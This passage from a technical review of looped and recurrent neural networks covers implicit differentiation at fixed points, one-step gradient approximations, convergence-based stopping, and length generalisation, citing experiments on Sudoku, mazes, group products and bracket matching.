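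The value gradient depends on the physical state, which a good controller has to track anyway, so a successful readout alone would not have shown that a network had learned more than the state. A linear readout from the true physical state already explained 87% of the variation in the value gradient along optimal paths. Leeftink and colleagues recalculated this baseline for the situations each network encountered. When trained on reward alone, only one of six recurrent designs, the S6 layer used in Mamba, clearly exceeded it, by about five percentage points. Adding a loss that taught the value gradient raised five of the six above the baseline, so reward training alone had not reliably produced this additional information.

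Even the S6 result is a correlation. A stronger test, modelled on the transplant experiment, would change the part of the hidden state that appears to encode an outcome's value, leave the information about the physical state alone, and check whether the network acts to bring about the newly favoured outcome. Researchers would then block the network's usual route to that outcome. A network with a goal should find another route, while one that had learned a fixed response would repeat actions that no longer work. The test should also use situations where the proposed goal predicts different actions from the training reward and from simpler habits, because all three may predict the same action during training.

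## Training through the loop and running it for longer

A loop can settle without following a gradient. The shrunk rotation brings every state to the origin, yet its updates are not gradient steps, even with preconditioning. Nearby states return to a fixed point if every eigenvalue of the update's Jacobian J has an absolute value below 1, even if J is asymmetric or has complex eigenvalues.

If the loop settles, further passes leave the settled answer unchanged, the size of the last change in the hidden state shows when to stop, and a training program can compute its gradient from the final state without storing the earlier passes. Confirming these predictions shows that the loop settles, but it is not evidence that the loop lowers a latent objective by following its gradient, because the predictions follow from settling alone.

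### The gradient at a fixed point

Training has to know how the final state depends on the weights. Let the update be h ← F(h, θ), where θ stands for the weights and the input stays fixed, and let h* be a fixed point, so h* = F(h*, θ). A change in θ alters F directly and also moves h*, which the loop feeds back into F. Differentiating both sides therefore gives

dh*/dθ = J dh*/dθ + ∂F/∂θ

and solving for the derivative gives

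dh*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ

This method is called implicit differentiation. It requires I − J to be invertible, which is true if every eigenvalue of J is below 1 in absolute value. The inverse then equals the series I + J + J² + …, where Jᵏ carries the weights' effect k passes before the last. These terms shrink as k grows, which is the vanishing gradient problem that MomentumRNN was meant to slow. In *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, Labovich (2026) proves the matching result for changes in the input, showing that the derivative of the whole run approaches the implicit formula as the number of passes grows.

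This derivation doesn't require J to be symmetric. If we add 1 to the first coordinate at every pass of the shrunk rotation, the fixed point moves from (0, 0) to about (0.55, 0.50), as the formula predicts. To train the network, a program has to solve (I − Jᵀ)u = g, where g is the gradient of the outer loss with respect to h*. It can do this by repeating u ← Jᵀu + g. If J were symmetric, it could instead use the usually faster conjugate gradient method, as MesaNet does.

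### The one-step gradient

HRM's training uses less compute by approximating (I − J)⁻¹ with I, the first term of the series. As a result, the gradient passes through only the last update of each of HRM's two modules (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026, *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*).

The one-step approximation is accurate if the state has reached a fixed point and J is small there. The loop h ← 0.9h + θ has its fixed point at 10θ, so the exact derivative is 10, but the one-step value is 1. Differentiating through two passes gives 1.9, and through ten passes about 6.5. The one-step gradient is exact in directions where J has eigenvalue 0 and far too small where the eigenvalue is near 1, so it underweights the directions in which the loop settles slowly. A larger learning rate can't correct this, because it scales every direction by the same factor.

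A descent step using the one-step gradient can even increase the outer loss. For example, the loop h₁ ← 4h₂ + b₁ and h₂ ← b₂ settles at (b₁ + 4b₂, b₂) within two passes. If the outer loss is h₁ − h₂, its value at the fixed point is b₁ + 3b₂, so the exact gradient with respect to (b₁, b₂) is (1, 3). The one-step gradient is (1, −1), so a step against it lowers b₁ and raises b₂ by the same amount, which increases the loss.

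For weights that simply add to the state, as b₁ and b₂ do, this can't happen if the loop is stable and J is symmetric, as it is in the gradient form, because (I − J)⁻¹ is then positive definite. It also can't happen if each pass shortens every small disturbance, even when J is not symmetric.

HRM often fails to meet the conditions for the approximation. Park and Rusch located a correct fixed point for 55.2% of the Sudoku puzzles they tried, and measured how long HRM's state took to come close to it and stay there. The median was 1,032 layer applications, or 43 passes of 24 layers each, but HRM trains with at most 16 passes. J is probably not small either. In the Sudoku loops that Labovich found to settle, its largest eigenvalue was between 0.89 and 0.97 in absolute value. For an eigenvalue of 0.96, the one-step gradient captures only a twenty-fifth of the exact effect in that direction. It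 therefore seems more accurate to say that training teaches HRM's last updates to improve whatever state they receive.

### How much of the loop to differentiate

Shakhvalieva and colleagues varied the length of the gradient path in a 13.6-million-parameter model with the same nested structure as HRM. The model had to fill in the missing operators in an arithmetic expression, given the expression's value. Values in training ran from 0 to 101, and a harder test used values from 102 to 201. Each step of the model contained four high-level cycles, with two low-level updates in each. All runs used the same forward computation and differed only in how many of the final cycles and low-level updates the gradient passed through. The table gives accuracy at the end of training.

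| High-level cycles differentiated | One low-level update: trained range (%) | One low-level update: larger values (%) | Two low-level updates: trained range (%) | Two low-level updates: larger values (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.35 | 13.87 | 98.12 | 23.71 |
| 2 | 99.54 | 7.93 | 96.34 | 71.16 |
| 3 | 99.60 | 8.80 | 95.92 | 47.46 |
| 4 | 99.31 | 65.53 | 89.08 | 59.88 |

The first cell in each of the first two columns corresponds to HRM's path. The best score on larger values came from two cycles with both low-level updates, so Shakhvalieva and colleagues conclude that an intermediate path is best. The evidence for this is thin, though. With one low-level update, the longest path was by far the best. Every cell is a single run with the same seed on one task, and the jump from 8.80% to 65.53% between neighbouring settings suggests that chance may matter a lot. Even the longest path covered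 only one step out of as many as 16, so the experiment did not include full backpropagation.

The poor result for HRM's path is clearer, since it nearly mastered the trained range but failed outside it. The number of differentiated updates alone does not explain the differences. Three cycles with one low-level update per cycle scored 8.80%, while two cycles with two per cycle scored 71.16%, although both contain six updates in total.

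If the state had settled, longer paths would approximate the exact gradient better. The fall from 71.16% to 59.88% therefore means either that the state had not settled or that a more accurate gradient does not always improve generalisation. Neither explanation depends on whether the loop has a latent objective.

### Running Equilibrium Reasoners for longer

If a loop settles on correct answers, extra passes should solve problems that were unfinished when the training budget ran out. Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, tested this with a loop based on the Tiny Recursive Model. They started each run from a random state and used the update

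h ← h + 0.95(F(h) − h) + 0.01ε

where ε is Gaussian noise. Random starts train the network to reach the answer from many places, and the noise can dislodge the state from a poor fixed point. The factor 0.95 damps oscillation. It turns an eigenvalue of −1, which would make the state alternate forever, into −0.9, but changes an eigenvalue of 0.9 only to 0.905.

Training used at most 16 iterations, and the tests used up to 1,024, equivalent to more than 40,000 layers. The table gives results for single runs on a test set called Sudoku-Lite. In the last two columns, a trained halting score could stop a run early.

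| Iterations allowed | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy with halting (%) | Average iterations with halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 84.3 | 84.0 | 5.4 |
| 64 | 90.9 | 90.1 | 10.9 |
| 256 | 94.6 | 93.7 | 23.8 |
| 1,024 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 58.7 |

The prediction held far beyond the training budget, with diminishing returns. On mazes with a single solution, going from 16 to 64 iterations raised accuracy from 82.2% to 88.9%. The random starts and noise mattered most on these mazes, where they raised accuracy at 16 iterations from 44.9% to 82.2%, compared with a rise from 84.8% to 86.4% on Sudoku.

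Huang, Geng and Kolter describe the updates as "descending the internal landscape", but they measured the residual ‖F(h) − h‖, which also falls steadily in the shrunk rotation. Energy-Based Reasoners also improved with extra steps, so such improvement does not distinguish loops that descend an energy from loops that only converge to a fixed point.

Whether a small residual indicates a correct answer also depends on the network. Huang, Geng and Kolter ran several attempts per puzzle and compared choosing the attempt with the smallest residual to taking a majority vote. Choosing by residual worked at least as well as the vote in Equilibrium Reasoners, but it could do worse in the Tiny Recursive Model because some attempts settled on wrong answers.

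Extra passes help much less on some tasks. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained their model on Conway's Game of Life, where it had to predict the board after a given number of updates. In one run, accuracy peaked after three to five passes, then stayed flat or fell slightly through pass 24. The model's accuracy was about the same on boards ten updates beyond its training range (64.04%) as on boards within it (64.01%), so it evidently did not use one pass for each board update.

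### Stopping when the state settles

In *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), the model stops iterating when its state settles. It normalises its layers' outputs so that the state can't grow without limit, and a further modification limits oscillation around the fixed point. It also drops HRM's separate high-level and low-level states. Among models with 7 million parameters, it outperformed its baselines on Sudoku, mazes, ARC-AGI-1 and the groups A₅ and S₅.

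When Park and Rusch ran the released model on Sudoku-Extreme, every run eventually met the stopping rule. Half had stopped by step 122, but the slowest 5% took 3,769 steps or more. The answer was wrong in 8.9% of runs, so wrong fixed points, which Ren and Liu found in HRM, remain a problem even in a network designed to settle.

A stopping rule can work even if the full state never settles. Park and Rusch's Quotient Recurrent Reasoner represents each token's state with complex numbers. Rotating all of a token's numbers by the same angle never changes the decoded answer, and the stopping rule ignores such rotations. The state can therefore keep rotating after everything relevant to the answer has stopped changing. On Sudoku-Extreme, the model stopped after a median of 27 steps, and 0.1% of the stopped runs were wrong. However, 2% of runs had not stopped after 35,000 steps.

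### From easy problems to harder ones

Equilibrium Reasoners drew its Sudoku test puzzles from the same benchmark as its training puzzles. Labovich trained one-layer looped Transformers on easy problems with up to 30 passes and tested them on hard problems after 500 passes. In the prefix-sum task, the network outputs whether the number of ones so far is odd at each position in a string of bits. The training strings had 32 bits and the test strings had 512. The harder Sudoku puzzles required more backtracking by a standard solver, and the harder chess puzzles had higher ratings. The table gives the best ten-seed average for each type of network on the hard problems.

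| Task | Loop with input fed back (%) | Loop with input only at the start (%) | Unlooped Transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix sums | 99.9 | 0.0 | – |
| Sudoku | 34.7 | 8.5 | 0.2 |
| Chess | 41.3 | 17.2 | 40.5 |

Prefix sums are the strongest evidence for running a loop longer. Labovich restricted attention to a window of five positions, so information could travel only a few positions per pass. A correct answer at 512 bits must therefore have taken far more than 30 passes. On Sudoku, the best loop solved 57.8% of new easy puzzles, but much of its ability did not carry over to hard ones. On chess, an unlooped network with roughly ten times as many parameters did about as well as the loop.

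Labovich also explains why the loop should receive the input on every pass. If the input determines only the starting state, every input shares the same fixed points, and for almost all weights there are at most countably many of them. The input can only select one. If the loop receives the input on every pass, the fixed point can vary smoothly with the input. This argument concerns only where the state settles, so it also applies to loops that rotate.

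Settling was not enough for success. Labovich checked whether several trained Sudoku loops settled, using five puzzles for each. One loop settled on four puzzles but solved none of the hard test puzzles. The loop with the highest hard-test accuracy, 37.1%, settled on only two, and a loop that settled on none still solved 5.5% of the hard puzzles. Five puzzles are too few to estimate how often a loop settles, but the first loop shows that a settled state can be useless.

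Extra passes can also reduce accuracy. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* trained loops to output the running product of a sequence of group elements at every position. For sequences of 32 elements from S₄, training used about 8 passes. Accuracy per position was 69% after 8 passes, rose to 97% after 16, and fell to 78% after 48. On the cyclic group of order 60, it fell from 75% after 8 passes to 5% after 48.

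Running the loop for longer helped at first because it finished an incomplete calculation. The solved region started at the beginning of the sequence and grew by a nearly constant number of positions per pass. The number of passes used in training determined this speed. Loops trained with one pass per element advanced one position per pass, and loops trained with a quarter as many passes advanced about four. The input length divided by the speed predicts how many passes to run, and stopping there gave close to the best result of any number of passes tried.

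The same paper repeated the prefix-sum test with attention over the whole input. Two of four runs were almost perfect at 128 bits, but every run failed completely at 256. Labovich's success at 512 bits may therefore depend on the narrow attention window, which keeps distant positions from interfering with each other.

### What a settled state conceals

Researchers often study a trained loop by deleting a pass or by comparing the Jacobians of successive passes. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* proves that once the state has reached a fixed point, these measurements give no information about earlier computation. Deleting a later pass leaves the output unchanged, and the Jacobian is the same on every later pass because the state is the same. If the state is only nearly settled, and the update draws nearby states together, the change in output and the difference between Jacobians are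 at most proportional to the state's remaining movement.

For example, suppose two loops use identical updates within a distance of 1 of the solution. Further away, one follows the gradient of an objective and the other tries candidate answers in a fixed order. Every measurement made within that distance gives the same result for both.

The problem also appeared in the paper's experiments. All 64 loops trained on parity and binary increments were perfect at the training lengths, but on longer inputs they ranged from complete failure to complete success. Deleting a single pass preserved every correct answer in all 50 loops that had enough correct answers to test. No similarity measure had a correlation with performance on longer inputs above 0.32 in absolute value.

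A more informative measure is the pass at which each position's decoded answer reaches its final value. To check that this tracks real computation, the paper overwrote the state at one position partway through a run. The damage spread only to later positions, and mainly to those the loop had not yet solved. In three groups of 16 training runs, loops that solved more of a 32-element input within their training budget tended to perform better on longer inputs, with rank correlations of 0.83, 0.90 and 0.58. Late measurements were somewhat informative on A₅, where they separated runs that had learned the task from runs that had failed.

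Eigenvalues near a solution therefore can't show how the loop reached it. The spirals that Park and Rusch found in HRM show that its last passes are not preconditioned gradient steps, but they don't show whether some objective fell while HRM was finding the answer. Similarly, real eigenvalues near a solution would not show that the loop had reached it by descent. A test of how the loop solves a problem has to use states from before the answer settles.

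### Token recurrences beyond their training length

In token recurrence the input keeps changing, so the question is whether the memory stays useful over many more tokens than in training. If we read the delta rule as online learning, which means learning from one example at a time, it does make a prediction about length. Suppose all keys have length 1 and a single matrix S* gives the right value for every key in the text. Each step then satisfies

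‖S_new − S*‖² = ‖S_old − S*‖² − b(2 − b)‖v − S_old k‖²

The squared distance to S* can't fall below zero. For a constant b between 0 and 2, the squared errors over a text of any length therefore add up to at most the initial squared distance divided by b(2 − b). A memory that satisfies these conditions would not degrade as the text grew longer.

The online-learning guarantee covers only the inner loss, and it fails if no single matrix fits every pair. It also disappears at b = 2, where b(2 − b) is zero. DeltaNet needed steps near b = 2 to track parity and swaps on sequences longer than those it was trained on, so on these tasks the guarantee is stronger for the version that does not generalise.

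In *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization*, Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues (2026) obtained much longer extrapolation by combining the two kinds of recurrence. Their network applies the same block several times for each observation and carries the resulting state to the next. They trained it on strings of up to 40 brackets, with 30 bracket types nested up to five deep, and asked it to predict the closing bracket needed at each point. At a length of 100,000 symbols, it was still right about 80% of the time. LSTM and Mamba2 baselines got worse soon after the training length, and a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had fallen to chance, about 50%, by 20,480 symbols.

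In a second task, the network had to predict the shortest route through a maze from local views. Takashiro and colleagues trained it on 19×19 mazes and tested it on 39×39 mazes. Accuracy on the larger mazes was 30.6% with one pass per observation, 59.5% with four, and 67.3% with either eight or sixteen. A network that ran a shared block five times scored 61.2%, while one with five separate layers scored 50.9% with about twice as many parameters. The scores for separate layers varied by about ten points between seeds, so the advantage of the shared block is less certain than the gain from extra passes.

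The successful blocks used attention or an LSTM with an added feed-forward network, and Takashiro and colleagues did not derive them from an inner loss. DeltaProduct, whose designers did start from several gradient steps per token, solved the small mazes but largely failed on the large ones, like other baselines. The online-learning reading therefore did not predict which design would generalise, although DeltaProduct differs from the successful designs in too many ways for this to be a clean test. Longhorn, also derived from a loss, extrapolated to much longer texts, but its trained version only approximates the derived update. A cleaner test would train two layers that differ only in whether they use the delta rule's error correction, and track the inner loss and accuracy as texts grow past the training length.
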